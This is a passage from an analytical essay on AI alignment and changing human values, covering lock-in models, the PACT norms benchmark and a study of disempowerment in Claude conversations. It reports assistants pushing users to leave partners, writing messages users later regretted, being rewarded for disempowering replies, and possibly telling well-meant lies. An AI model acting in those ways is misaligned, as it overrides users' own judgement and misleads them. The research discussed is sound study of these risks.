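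The idea behind ParetoUD is more attractive when we apply it to a single piece of advice. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own later judgment. The discouraged woman would say that the nudge had left her better off. Pettigrew therefore requires people to approve both before and after, and the nudge fails this test because she would not have approved before.

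### The same numbers, opposite verdicts

Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can urge her to exercise. While she is tired, urging is worth −100 to her and being left alone is worth 10. Once she has energy, urging is worth 100 and being left alone is worth −100. Many people would want the trainer to urge Diana to exercise but would not want an AI to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Because the two cases have the same numbers, no formula that uses only those numbers can recommend one and reject the other.

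One objection is that the model leaves out too much, for example that conspiracy theories are usually false and that Diana may have signed up for a trainer. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might separate the cases, but doubt that engineers could collect everything relevant from real people.

The totals also make sense only if we can add a person's scores from before and after their preferences change. Bob's original score of −100 might seem too mild for someone who dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist. But if we let him lower it until the AI leaves him alone, we should also let the later Bob raise his score in response, and there is no obvious place to stop.

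Given the scores, the models can show which kinds of influence an objective rewards, but not which are bad. We could relabel the job search so that the woman starts out believing a wife should earn less than her husband, and the assistant talks her into wanting a senior job. The totals would still be 14 and 12, but a feminist might now approve of the plan that scores 14, and a traditionalist might object to it.

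### Legitimate changes of value

If we can't tell good changes from bad ones by the numbers, we might be able to by how the changes come about. Nora Ammann (2023) argues in *Premise one* that human values are malleable. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones. Ammann provisionally judges a change by how far the person directs the process and can slow, stop or reverse it. Someone who suspects he is missing something in jazz and goes to concerts until he loves it passes this test, but someone who comes to love jazz because a cult used drugs and psychological pressure on her does not. Someone whose video feed keeps offering jazz until he is obsessed with it falls somewhere in between.

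*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real conversations, makes a similar distinction. If a user thinks over an AI's view and feels that their new view is authentically their own, the paper counts this as learning rather than value distortion.

The assistant that secretly discourages a job seeker fails Ammann's test, because she can't resist a plan she doesn't know about. The test is less useful for preferences that come from upbringing, because no child directs her own upbringing, whether her parents teach her that wives should obey their husbands or be their equals. And Benson's student could stop caring about her looks at any time if she wanted to. Ammann offers the test as a starting point and expects cases from parenting and education to lead to revisions.

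*Constructive Alignment*, by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, requires more than a good process. It divides preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, and treats alignment as steering how all of these develop. The person's values should remain coherent, rest on sound information and be ones she endorses on reflection. The AI should not manipulate her, and its influence should leave her more capable when the future is uncertain.

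The division into layers helps with the promotion case. The woman who fears a quarrel wants peace in the short term, which may conflict with her longer-term goals, and an assistant could point this out without questioning her values. The believer may have no such conflict. Her preference is coherent, she endorses it, and it may rest on no factual mistake. If the last condition means that she should keep enough income to live on her own, it counts against her preference, but then it is close to an item on Nussbaum's list.

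An assistant also has to know whether a person's values have changed at all. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, given facts such as each patient's number of children and years on the waiting list. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 choices, including six that came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated choice 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard.

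Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, while others seemed to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI should follow a change that comes from reflection but not one that comes from tiredness, though choices alone don't reveal the cause. Two weeks is also a short time for values to change, so the study is better evidence about random variation in people's choices than about moral growth.

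The noise matters for an assistant that keeps updating its picture of a user. Suppose it asks 100 women twice whether they would accept a promotion, and 5 of them have really changed their minds in between. If 15% of the other 95 also answer differently the second time, about 14 of the 19 changed answers would be noise. When a woman gives a new answer, the assistant could ask her what changed, which is better than ignoring the answer or acting on it at once.

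### Value lock-in

An assistant that updates too slowly has the opposite problem, value lock-in, in which AI systems hold people, or a whole society, to values they would otherwise have left behind. Tomašev and colleagues study this by simulating a population in which everyone has a personal assistant.

In the simulation, V stands for a person's values, M for the assistant's picture of them, and E for the values that work best in current social conditions. At each step, M moves a fraction λ of the way towards V, as the assistant learns about its user. V moves a fraction α of the way towards M, because the user keeps hearing from an assistant that reflects her past values. V also moves a fraction w of the way towards E, as she learns from experience. Her friends' values and random exploration also move V.

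If we leave out friends and randomness and let E drift at a steady speed v, these rules imply that the person ends up behind E by (v/w) × (1 + α/λ). With v = 0.01 and w = 0.1, she trails by 0.1 if there is no assistant (α = 0). With an assistant that influences her at α = 0.2 and learns slowly at λ = 0.1, she trails by 0.3. If the assistant learns four times as fast (λ = 0.4), she trails by 0.15.

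Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt as people and conditions change. They also describe a "trust trap" in their model, where people use an assistant more when its picture of them is accurate, even if they and the assistant have both lost touch with the society around them. The woman may therefore trust an assistant because it never challenges what she thinks.

The value of α is assumed rather than measured, so we don't know how strongly a real assistant pulls its user towards her past values. The model also assumes that people do better the closer their values are to E. That makes sense for a farmer moving to a city, but not always for someone facing an oppressive norm. If social conditions come to reward wives who earn less, a woman who holds out for equal pay will score badly, and an assistant that helps her will look like a cause of lock-in. Tomašev and colleagues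 say they make no ethical prescription and that resisting such changes can be a moral necessity.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes a cheaper way to keep an AI up to date than retraining it. If researchers at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop had succeeded in building AI, and people still used that AI as widely as they use language models today, it would be pushing people towards the values of the 1950s.

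Freedman's method learns a small set of scoring functions from many people's choices between answers, then represents each person by a set of weights on these functions. To answer a question, the AI writes several candidate answers, and a jury of people simulated from their weights ranks them and votes. Years later, developers ask new people a few of the old questions, work out their weights and add simulated versions of them to the jury. Updating the jury takes little work because the scoring functions stay the same.

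Freedman tests the method on simulated people from different centuries. In the largest group from the sixteenth century, the typical weight is −1.0 on equality and 1.2 on authority. In the largest group from the twenty-first, it is 1.2 on equality and −0.4 on authority. If one answer to the woman with the promotion appealed only to equality and another only to authority, the sixteenth-century group would vote for the answer based on authority and the twenty-first-century group for the one based on equality. The choice of voting rule can also affect which answer wins.

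The method updates the AI after people's values change, without judging whether the change is good. If most people came to disapprove of wives working, new jurors would move the AI towards that view. Freedman presents this neutrality as a practical advantage, and it does mean developers don't have to predict moral progress. But it also means that avoiding lock-in doesn't protect against oppressive norms, since a jury can move towards one as easily as away from one.

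Fixed scoring functions may also miss new moral questions. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that AI changes what words like "honesty" and "fairness" mean in practice, for instance by making it matter whether a person or a machine wrote a letter. The original data could not include people's views on a question they had never faced, and changing the weights on the old functions may not capture those views.

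### Preferences that never form

All these models start from preferences that people have or could come to have. Fazelpour and Magnani (2025), in *Aspirational Affordances of AI*, worry about what people never imagine for themselves. Stories, pictures and ideas make some futures easier to imagine than others. If AI systems distort or reduce the stories, pictures and ideas available to people, they can leave them less able to imagine possibilities that matter to them, which Fazelpour and Magnani call aspirational harm.

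Suppose a girl often asks an assistant for stories about her life as an adult, and in every story she helps a successful husband. No single story is insulting, and she may enjoy them all. But she may never think of running a company, and so never complain that the assistant left it out.

Novels and films have always had such effects. Fazelpour and Magnani think AI needs extra scrutiny because its stories are personal, interactive and mostly private, whereas anyone can criticise a film in public. AI is also changing how people in advertising, entertainment and other industries produce such material, and a few companies control the main systems. They accept that the effect of a picture or story depends on the person's experience, expectations and circumstances.

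Their case is mainly conceptual, so it doesn't establish how often this harm occurs. User ratings would be a poor way to find out, because the girl would rate her stories highly. A researcher could instead send the same request on behalf of many girls and boys and compare the futures the assistant offers them.

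## How current AI models treat norms and personal wishes

Developers can influence how an assistant handles a request like the woman's by writing a document that describes how it should behave. OpenAI and Anthropic publish theirs. According to *Who's in Charge?*, developers often use such documents to generate training data. Training doesn't always produce the behaviour a developer wants, so researchers have given models invented dilemmas and analysed their real conversations with users.

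### What Anthropic asks of Claude

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* asks Claude to consider what a person wants from a reply and the deeper goal behind the request. Claude should also let users decide matters "within their own life and purview". If a programmer wants to fix a bug in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can say so but should still try to fix it that way.

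Turning down a job is a decision about the woman's own life, so Claude should write the message. It should also give weight to her long-term flourishing, which could justify asking whether she has thought about the lost income. But Anthropic wants Claude to show this concern without being paternalistic, and it describes moralizing as disrespectful and flattery as corrosive. That counts against lecturing her on sexism or praising her for putting her husband first. Claude would best follow these rules by asking a question or two and then writing whatever she decides on.

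The rules are less helpful if she may have absorbed an oppressive norm. Anthropic accepts reliance on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection". This is close to Friedman's test of autonomy and has the same weakness, because Benson's student would endorse her beauty routine on reflection. Anthropic also doesn't want Claude to impose its own idea of what is good for people, but someone has to decide what long-term flourishing includes. Nussbaum would include an income of one's own, while the believer might include a marriage in which the husband provides.

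The rules are clearer if the husband asks for a message that will make his wife feel guilty for wanting the job. Anthropic distinguishes the people Claude acts for from other people whose interests it should consider. The husband is the user, but his wife's wellbeing still counts, and Claude should generally put being ethical before being helpful when the two conflict. Claude could refuse to help him manipulate her even if it hasn't decided whether the norm is unjust.

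Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it does. For example, an employer might give its staff a letter-writing tool and instruct Claude to draft letters and discuss nothing else. Claude should generally follow such a restriction if there is a plausible business reason for it. It would then draft a polite message for the woman without asking her any questions, and she might never see the instruction that prevented it from asking.

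### A test that sets norms against wishes

*Whose Norms?* describes a test called PACT, which the researchers built from two collections of cultural norms. One consists of short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. The other draws on Wikipedia, covers 149 countries and includes customs about dress, dating and education. For each norm, an OpenAI model wrote a plausible wish that conflicts with it. In India, for example, guests often wait for the host before eating, and the conflicting wish is to start while the food is hot.

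Each situation has an actor, who must choose what to do, and a receiver, whose country sets the local norm. The actor can come from the same country, a nearby one or a distant one. Each person can be younger or older, and male or female, which gives 16 combinations. The 6,640 situations produce 6,640 × 3 × 16 = 318,720 cases. The researchers also varied whether the actor, the receiver or both wanted to depart from the norm. The model had to choose between following the norm and allowing the personal preference.

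The main test covered GPT-5.4-mini and five small models that anyone can download. The researchers also tried larger versions of those five. They ran the test with a plain prompt and with one that told the model to balance norms and preferences.

| Share of answers that allowed the preference | Plain prompt | Prompt asking for balance | Larger version, average of both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 36% | 37% | Not tested |
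| Llama | 33% | 34% | 29% |
| DeepSeek | 16% | 24% | 23% |
| Qwen | 14% | 13% | 17% |
| OLMo | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| Mistral | Under 1% | Under 1% | 2% |

The researchers call Llama and GPT preference-permissive, though both followed the norm about two thirds of the time. They call Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen norm-dominant, and OLMo mixed. Some results depended heavily on the source of the cases. OLMo allowed the preference in 21% of cases from the etiquette stories but only 3% of those from Wikipedia, while DeepSeek allowed it in 2% of the etiquette cases and 24% of the Wikipedia ones.

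The differences come partly from training. The researchers compared the downloadable models with versions from before instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a text predictor to act as an assistant. Tuning made Llama much more likely to allow preferences and Qwen slightly more likely, but it made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to follow the norm. Developers' public descriptions of their training are too general to explain why the effects differed.

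A wish counted for more when the other person shared it. The larger models allowed a departure from the norm in 26% of cases where both the actor and the receiver wanted it, but in only 2% where the actor wanted it and the receiver didn't. They usually chose the norm even when both people wanted to depart from it. If the same pattern held for marriage, a couple who both wanted the wife to take a better-paid job would usually be told to follow custom.

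The stakes for the person made almost no difference to whether the models allowed a wish. They allowed 24.4% of wishes about minor convenience and 23.5% of those about weightier matters such as health, safety or privacy. Scanlon's test would treat the two groups very differently, because it depends on how serious each person's objection is. But the comparison is rough, because the researchers sorted the wishes by keywords, and the weightier wishes may also have conflicted with weightier norms.

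### Who gets room to depart from a norm

According to the summary figures in *Whose Norms?*, country shifted the models' behaviour by 7.8%, age by 1% and gender by 0.7%. But the share of answers that allowed the preference, averaged over the models, ranged from 2.7% in one country to 35.2% in another.

The models were more permissive in Western and Latin American settings than in most of Asia, the Middle East and North Africa. Llama was most permissive about Australia, Brazil, New Zealand, Canada and the United States. It was strictest about Bangladesh, South Sudan, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Saudi Arabia.

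Some of this may be reasonable. Breaking a norm can be more dangerous in some countries than in others, and the collections don't contain the same norms for every country. But the researchers warn that the models may also have learned stereotypes, because much of their training text comes from English-speaking countries and may portray other places as more traditional. Whatever the cause, a Pakistani woman who wants to ignore a custom may get less support than a Canadian woman with a similar wish, even if the custom does her more harm.

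The models also allowed the preference less often when the actor came from the country where the scene took place (12.2% of cases) than when the actor came from elsewhere (up to 16.7%). It makes some sense to forgive a visitor who doesn't know the rules. But a local woman may have to live with an oppressive rule for the rest of her life, while a visitor can leave in a week.

The models allowed the preference slightly more often for female actors (15.1%) than for male ones (14.3%), the opposite of what a critic of sexism might expect. This is weak evidence about oppressive norms, because many of the norms in the test apply equally to men and women. A model could be strict with women about dress and marriage but slightly lenient with them about table manners, and the average would not show it. The researchers caution against concluding that the models are free of gender bias.

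PACT doesn't assess whether a norm is unjust. In one case, a diner in the United States decides whether to leave a 15–20% tip or just round up the bill. In another, an American woman visiting a home in Afghanistan decides whether to cover her hair before going out. PACT scores both the same way. A waiter who loses a tip has an obvious complaint against the diner, but it is harder to say who has a comparable complaint against a woman who shows her hair. A model's advice to cover it could be based on approval of the norm, politeness to her hosts or her safety, and the score doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

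The example closest to the promotion case is about a wedding in China. The actor can either involve both families and follow the customary process or plan the wedding privately. DeepSeek always allowed private planning, Llama and Qwen did so 44% of the time, and Mistral and OLMo never did. A person with this problem could therefore get opposite advice depending on which assistant she used.

### People disagree about their own norms

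The researchers also put 63 of the etiquette scenarios to 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, and collected 4,098 usable answers. Participants said what they would do in the actor's place and what most people in the situation would consider appropriate.

In Brazil, 42% of answers about what people would do themselves favoured the individual wish, compared with 30% of answers about what others would expect. In India the figures were 24% and 19%. In the United States and South Africa, however, people were slightly more likely to follow the norm themselves than to say that others would expect it. This doesn't fit the common idea that people in individualist countries put their own wishes first. One possible reason is that people often choose to be polite even when they don't think politeness requires it.

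Participants agreed with one another least about scenarios set in their own countries, where the more popular answer won about 80% of the votes, compared with nearly 90% for scenarios set abroad. They also chose the personal wish more often at home, in 34% of scenarios, compared with 21% of those set in a distant country.

The models did the reverse, giving locals the least leeway. The comparison is imperfect, because people and models answered different questions about different sets of scenarios, and none of the participants came from the Middle East or East Asia. Still, it suggests that the models treat local norms somewhat as a cautious tourist would. He may take off his shoes in every house because he read the rule in a guidebook, while locals know which of their friends don't care.

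The models also answered the same questions as the participants. GPT matched the majority's choice most often, but this is easy when most people follow the norm. Recognising which scenarios divide people is harder. To measure this, the researchers had each model answer as people of various countries, ages and genders, and checked whether its answers varied more on the scenarios where people disagreed more. GPT did best, with a correlation of 0.24, so the variation in its answers accounted for only about 6% of the variation in human agreement.

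The models were sometimes far stricter than people. In a scenario about a bus in Argentina, 73% of participants would have stayed seated for comfort instead of offering their seat, but none of the models would. In one about dinner in Singapore, 80% of participants would have arrived without a gift, while the models gave that answer 20% of the time. These figures are rough because each scenario got only about 33 answers per question.

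Telling the models whom to answer for, by giving a participant's country, age and gender, did not reliably bring their answers closer to the human ones. Qwen's and OLMo's answers moved closer, but DeepSeek's moved further away. An assistant that learns its user's nationality may therefore give her worse advice about her own country.

### What a forced choice leaves out

PACT mostly covers people who want to break a norm, whereas the woman in the promotion case wants to follow one. The researchers left out cases in which both people prefer the norm, because the model would have no conflict to resolve. That excludes the believer if her husband agrees with her. The test can show whether a model supports someone who resists a norm, but not whether the model would ask a question when a person may have absorbed one.

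The believer fits one version of the test if her husband would welcome the higher salary. She is then the actor, who favours the norm, and he is the receiver, who would rather ignore it. The larger models sided with the receiver in 8.7% of such cases. The other 91.3% should not count as failures, since the career at stake is hers, not her husband's.

The test also rules out the reply that seemed best for her. A model can only say either that the actor should follow the norm or that the preference is acceptable, with one sentence of explanation. It can't ask her anything or suggest that she take a week to decide. Two models with the same score might give quite different advice if they could write freely.

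The wording of the question matters too. Models chose the individual wish 33% of the time on average when asked what they would personally do, and 15% of the time when asked what most people would consider appropriate. Someone who asks an assistant "What would you do?" might therefore get bolder advice than someone who asks "What should I do?"

The order of the options also affected some models' answers. On questions about what is appropriate, OLMo chose the norm 65% of the time when it came first and 98% of the time when it came second. The main test presented the options in random order, so this shouldn't favour either answer overall. But it suggests that some answers depend more on the order of the options than on any stable view about norms.

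### When an assistant gets norms as guidance

Some developers want models to pay more attention to local norms. *NORMCRAFT* (November 2026) uses two models for this. The first lists the norms that seem to apply to the user's question, and the second uses that list to write the answer. In one example, a user who asks for advice about sunscreen also gets a recommendation about suitable clothing.

The researchers trained the norm-writing model on 1,290 examples from 124 countries and regions. They took the norms from PACT's statements about following the local culture and left out the conflicting wishes. Nearly half of the examples describe someone breaking a norm, and most of these teach the model to explain how the behaviour conflicts with local practice.

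On one set of 483 questions, the method raised the share of answers that mentioned at least one expected norm from 52% to 77%. Two people who checked answers to a sample of 50 questions, without knowing which system wrote each one, found a similar improvement. They gave a slightly higher score to a version that used an untrained norm-writer with a few examples in its prompt, but the difference was too small to tell which is better.

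A higher score doesn't mean the advice is better for the user. The researchers acknowledge that they measured agreement with a list of norms, not whether users benefit or whether the communities concerned endorse those norms. They also warn that the method risks "treating a prevalent practice as an obligation".

Suppose a woman asks for help declining a promotion and says only that the timing is bad. The norm-writing model might add that husbands in her country usually earn more than their wives. If the assistant mentions this in its reply, it introduces a reason she never gave, and she may wonder whether her family will expect her to decline. If she had hoped to be talked out of declining, the remark could instead lead her to go through with it.

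The researchers recommend letting users dispute a norm, explain their circumstances, and reject advice based on the norm. When a norm conflicts with what a user says she needs, individual agency and protection from harm should guide the answer. These safeguards work well for someone who objects to a norm, but they would do little for someone who believes in it, because she has no reason to dispute it.

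### Handing decisions to Claude

Real conversations show what people ask for when they aren't limited to two answers. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to find out how often an assistant might disempower its users. The researchers, most of them from Anthropic or the University of Toronto, counted an assistant as disempowering people if it leaves them with false beliefs, leads them to value judgements that are not authentically their own, or leads them to act against their values.

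A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the study mainly measures the potential for disempowerment. A small model first filtered out conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each kind of disempowerment. For example, a user who says "I only trust your ethical guidance" shows severe potential for distorted value judgements. On conversations that people had also rated, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human ratings. This supports the model's ratings of extreme cases more than its distinction between mild and moderate ones.

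Severe potential was rare. Its most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common on personal subjects, appearing in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

In conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgements, Claude most often judged someone's character. In one group of conversations about romantic relationships, it called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them, without asking what the users valued. In conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted action, it most often wrote complete messages for users to send, usually about personal relationships. Some users sent these messages and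 regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Writing a message to an employer is a similar service, but the promotion case would probably get a low rating because the woman has already decided what to do and asks only for help with the wording. The rating would rise if she repeatedly asked Claude what to do and followed its instructions. It could also rise if she asked whether a good wife would accept and Claude answered either yes or no.

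The study therefore measures whether the assistant takes over a user's judgement, not whether an oppressive norm has already shaped it. The researchers treat values as something each person must discover for themselves, and say that deferring to others is not in itself disempowering. By this definition, Claude wouldn't disempower the Deferential Wife by helping her defer if deference is authentically one of her values. This raises the dispute over procedural accounts of autonomy again, and a classifier that reads one conversation can't resolve it.

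### What users and preference models reward

The researchers also sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a higher share of thumbs up than average. An assistant trained only to earn good ratings might learn to take over more of people's decisions.

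Where the transcript contained signs of actual harm, users gave ratings well below average if they had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't theirs, partly because the researchers identified many of these cases by expressions of regret. But users who had come to believe something false still gave higher ratings than average, presumably because they didn't know it was false. The woman might similarly be pleased with an assistant that told her most marriages fail when the wife earns more.

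The ratings don't prove that people prefer to be disempowered. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Someone who asks for a complete message may give a thumbs up because the message was well written.

The researchers also tested a preference model, a reward model trained on people's judgements. They wrote 360 conversations in which a disempowering reply was especially likely and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then checked which answers the preference model scored highest in larger and larger groups of these answers.

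The size of the group can affect how often the preference model picks a disempowering answer. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30% of answers are disempowering. If the model's ranking is unrelated to disempowerment, its pick will be disempowering 30% of the time, regardless of group size. If it always ranks disempowering answers below the others, it will pick one only when every answer in the group is disempowering. With four independent answers, that happens 0.3⁴ of the time, or less than 1%.

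The real preference model behaved more like the indifferent one. Using it to choose from more answers didn't change the rate of disempowering replies much, although Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It didn't favour disempowering replies, as users apparently did, but it did little to discourage them. The measurement is noisy because the grading model sometimes graded nearly identical answers differently, for example just because one added a phrase like "but you know best".

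The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't identify the cause. Claude may have changed, users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started giving ratings. All these conversations took place before Anthropic published its new rules in January 2026, so the study can't show whether those rules have made a difference.

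### What a transcript can't record

Unlike PACT, usage records capture real requests and full replies, but nobody controls who asks for what. If Claude questioned more women than men about declining a promotion, that might be because the women mentioned their families more often. PACT can vary the actor's gender while holding everything else fixed, but it covers only situations and wishes that the researchers supplied.

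Records of single conversations also end too soon to show whether users later regret their decisions. The study found signs that users had acted against their values in 0.018% of conversations, and no clear case of a user adopting a value judgement that wasn't their own. The researchers expect the true rates to be higher, because people may regret a decision without returning to tell the assistant, or may never recognise what happened.

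Suppose the woman thanks Claude for the message and closes the window. The transcript would look the same if she stayed content with her choice for the rest of her life, if she regretted it when her husband lost his job, or if he would have been delighted for her to accept.

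## Which alignment target fits the evidence

The assistant has to answer the woman before anyone can know whether she will regret declining the promotion, and its answer depends on its alignment target. The proposed targets differ in who decides what the assistant should serve and in how much of a harmful norm they pass on.

### From instructions to values

Gabriel distinguishes six targets. An assistant could do what a person tells it to do, what she means, what her behaviour suggests she prefers, what she would prefer if she were rational and informed, what is objectively good for her, or what morality requires as she or her society understands it.

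| Target | Who decides | Social influences that get through | In the promotion case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The user | All of them | Writes the message exactly as she words it |
| Intentions | The user | All of them | Writes a message that does what she means it to do |
| Revealed preferences | The user, through her past choices | All that affected those choices | Helps her decline if she has turned down similar jobs |
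| Informed preferences | The user, after someone corrects her mistakes | Those that don't depend on a mistake | Helps the believer decline, but may lead the woman who fears a quarrel to accept |
| Interests | Whoever defines a good life | Those that fit the definition | Depends on how much an income counts against a quiet marriage |
| Values | Whoever picks the morality | Those that the morality approves | Depends on whether that morality includes the norm |

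King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, is the usual warning against following instructions literally. If the woman tells the assistant to say that she isn't interested in management, and it passes that on literally, she could lose every later offer. An assistant that understood her intention would limit the message to this job but, like the literal one, wouldn't question the norm.

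Gabriel also notes that revealed preferences are reliable only for situations a person has already faced. This may be the first time anyone has offered the woman a job that pays more than her husband's. Her past choices are also ambiguous. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone who puts her career before her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or under social pressure to succeed. An assistant could therefore mistake social pressure for ambition, or compliance with a norm for contentment.

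Gabriel thinks people disagree less about interests than about most moral questions. Nearly everyone would count health, safety, food, shelter, education, autonomy, relationships and a sense of self-worth among a person's interests. This list is enough to show that wife-beating is wrong, but it doesn't settle the promotion case. A higher income would give the woman more independence but might strain her marriage, and the list doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get.

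Gabriel favours principles, partly because they can combine the other targets. For example, an assistant could follow its user's directions except where that would harm somebody else. To choose the principles, he suggests looking for ones that different traditions already share, such as basic human rights, or holding votes and public discussions. He doesn't want designers to look for the one true morality and build it in, because reasonable people would still disagree with it and a powerful technology that enforced it could dominate them. He also doesn't want an assistant simply to adopt the morality of the country it is used in, since some oppressive practices have wide support.

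Gabriel also considers John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules without knowing who they will turn out to be. Someone choosing an assistant's rules this way might turn out to be the believer, the woman who fears a quarrel, or either woman's husband. That person would have reason to reject both an assistant that lectures believers and one that never mentions a fact the frightened woman needs. They would probably accept one that asks a short question and then follows the user's decision. Gabriel himself suggests, more tentatively, that people behind the veil would want to keep control over AI because they value their freedom.

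### What full information leaves in place

The believer could know every relevant fact and still decline, because "a husband should provide" isn't a prediction and evidence about what will happen can't refute it. Following her informed preferences seems to respect her wishes while correcting her errors, but it might not change her choice.

Better reasoning doesn't remove the norm either, if reasoning well only means choosing effective means to one's ends. Some philosophers, including Kant and Derek Parfit, think ends themselves can be irrational. On their view, it would be irrational to devote one's life to counting blades of grass, however much one wanted to. But a designer who relied on this idea would have to decide whether wanting to earn less than one's husband is also irrational. Gabriel rejects this approach because people who accept the idea still disagree about which ends are rational.

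We could also count experience as information, and ask what the believer would want if she knew what ten years as the higher earner were like. She might well have given up the norm by then. But ten contented years as the lower earner might have strengthened it, and we can't choose between these two versions of her just by requiring that she be "fully informed". Edelman and colleagues make this point about corrected preferences in general. Someone has to decide what counts as full information, or which choices to exclude because of addiction, and they can't settle that by looking at the preferences themselves.

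Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is the most ambitious version of this target, and it applies to humanity as a whole. Besides correcting for ignorance and bad reasoning, an AI should consider what we would wish if we "had grown up farther together", according to the definition quoted in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024). Imagining a different upbringing could remove an absorbed norm. If the believer had grown up among many kinds of families, her mother's rule might have seemed like one custom among several.

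The definition also refers to the people we wish we were, which could strengthen the norm, because the believer may wish she were a more devoted wife. Yudkowsky wants the AI to act where people's extrapolated wishes converge, but Leibo and colleagues doubt that they would. If people's extrapolated wishes about marriage still conflicted, the AI would have no instruction about the promotion.

Nobody can carry out the extrapolation and check the result, so people would have to trust the AI's guess. Klingefjord and colleagues object that extrapolation treats people as black boxes. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, add that an AI might tell well-meant lies if it concluded that idealised people would approve of them. It could assure the woman that her husband will be delighted if it predicted that she would later be glad of the lie.

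### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that designers stop looking for the right set of preferences and ask what a good assistant would do for a person, given the preferences that person has. People already judge many professionals this way. For example, a pharmacist filling a prescription for sleeping pills should check the dose and warn the patient about alcohol, but she needn't find out whether his wish to sleep is authentic.

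A good assistant, on this view, doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, or that her preferences in one situation carry over to another. When a choice is hard, it helps her understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It lets her values change but doesn't manipulate them. It also considers other people, so it might try to dissuade a user who wants to hurt someone in anger, and might refuse to help with direct harm.

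An assistant that met these standards would probably ask the woman a question, offer a fact or two and write the message. It wouldn't first have to establish whether her preference is adaptive or autonomous, which it can't do from one request, and this is a large advantage over the other targets. The proposal also fits how companies already train assistants, since raters mostly judge answers by similar standards.

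But the norm can still shape the standards. A community might decide that a good assistant reminds wives of their duties. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by an AI system to negotiate its standards, much as a society agrees on the rules of the road that a self-driving car must follow. They expect people to agree on rules for a particular role more easily than on a ranking of everything they value. Where people can't agree and outsiders would suffer little harm, each group could run its own AI system. That works for two chess clubs with different rules, but less well for a community whose assistant discourages wives from taking better jobs, because the people it harms are inside the group.

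They also warn against giving every opinion the same weight. If most raters don't notice a certain kind of demeaning remark, a system trained on their average judgement won't detect it either. One remedy is to choose raters from among the people a harm affects most, but this has limits. In the surveys on wife-beating, women in most countries accepted it more often than men did, so a panel of wives might approve a bad rule by a larger majority than a panel of husbands would.

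Another remedy is to give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. One woman who objected to being beaten could then block the rule, however many others accepted it. But a husband might object just as strongly to earning less than his wife. To avoid giving him a veto too, the negotiators would have to judge how good his reason is rather than how upset he feels, which brings them back to Scanlon's test.

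### Deciding what counts as a value

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan, Klingefjord, Gabriel and colleagues try to separate values from social pressure before anyone negotiates. They think preferences are a poor record of what people care about, because a preference can express a deep commitment, an addiction or a passing fashion. Written principles have a similar problem. Someone who contributes the slogan "family values" may have thought hard about how to raise children, or may only be showing which side she is on.

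They propose thick models of value, which put limits on what can count as a value. They compare this to grammar, which limits how people can form a sentence but not what they can say with it. They describe four kinds of limit, and a model can combine them:

- **Subject.** Count only what a person sees as part of living well, and leave out what she wants merely as a means.
- **Practice.** Count a norm only if a community really treats it as binding, or a value only if people have used it in real moral situations.
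- **Fitness.** Count what remains good from many people's points of view, or what people could justify to one another.
- **Improvement.** Count what corrects a mistake in an earlier value, or shows how to reconcile two values that conflict.

How much these limits would filter out depends on which ones a designer uses. The norm about wives' pay passes the limit on subject, because the believer thinks a good marriage includes a husband who provides. It passes the limit on practice wherever families and neighbours enforce it. It fails the limit on fitness if fitness means that the norm can be justified to a wife who wants the job. Whether it counts as an improvement depends on who compares it with the alternatives.

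Edelman and colleagues say their approach leaves open which values people should hold. But the limits that don't restrict the content of values also allow this norm, and requiring a justification excludes it only by judging what it does to people. A designer therefore can't stay completely neutral and also filter out oppressive norms. Edelman and colleagues also describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

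Even the limit on subject would help an assistant. The woman who fears a quarrel wants to decline only to avoid her husband's silence. If the assistant asked what she hoped to gain, she might say "peace at home", and it could help her look for other ways to get it. Edelman and colleagues give the example of a user who says she wants to be healthy. Before making a plan, the assistant would find out whether she means enjoying physical activity or improving her test results.

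### Voting on which value is wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues built one of the few working examples and tested it with 500 people, chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. The questions concerned a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old wouldn't do his homework, and the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

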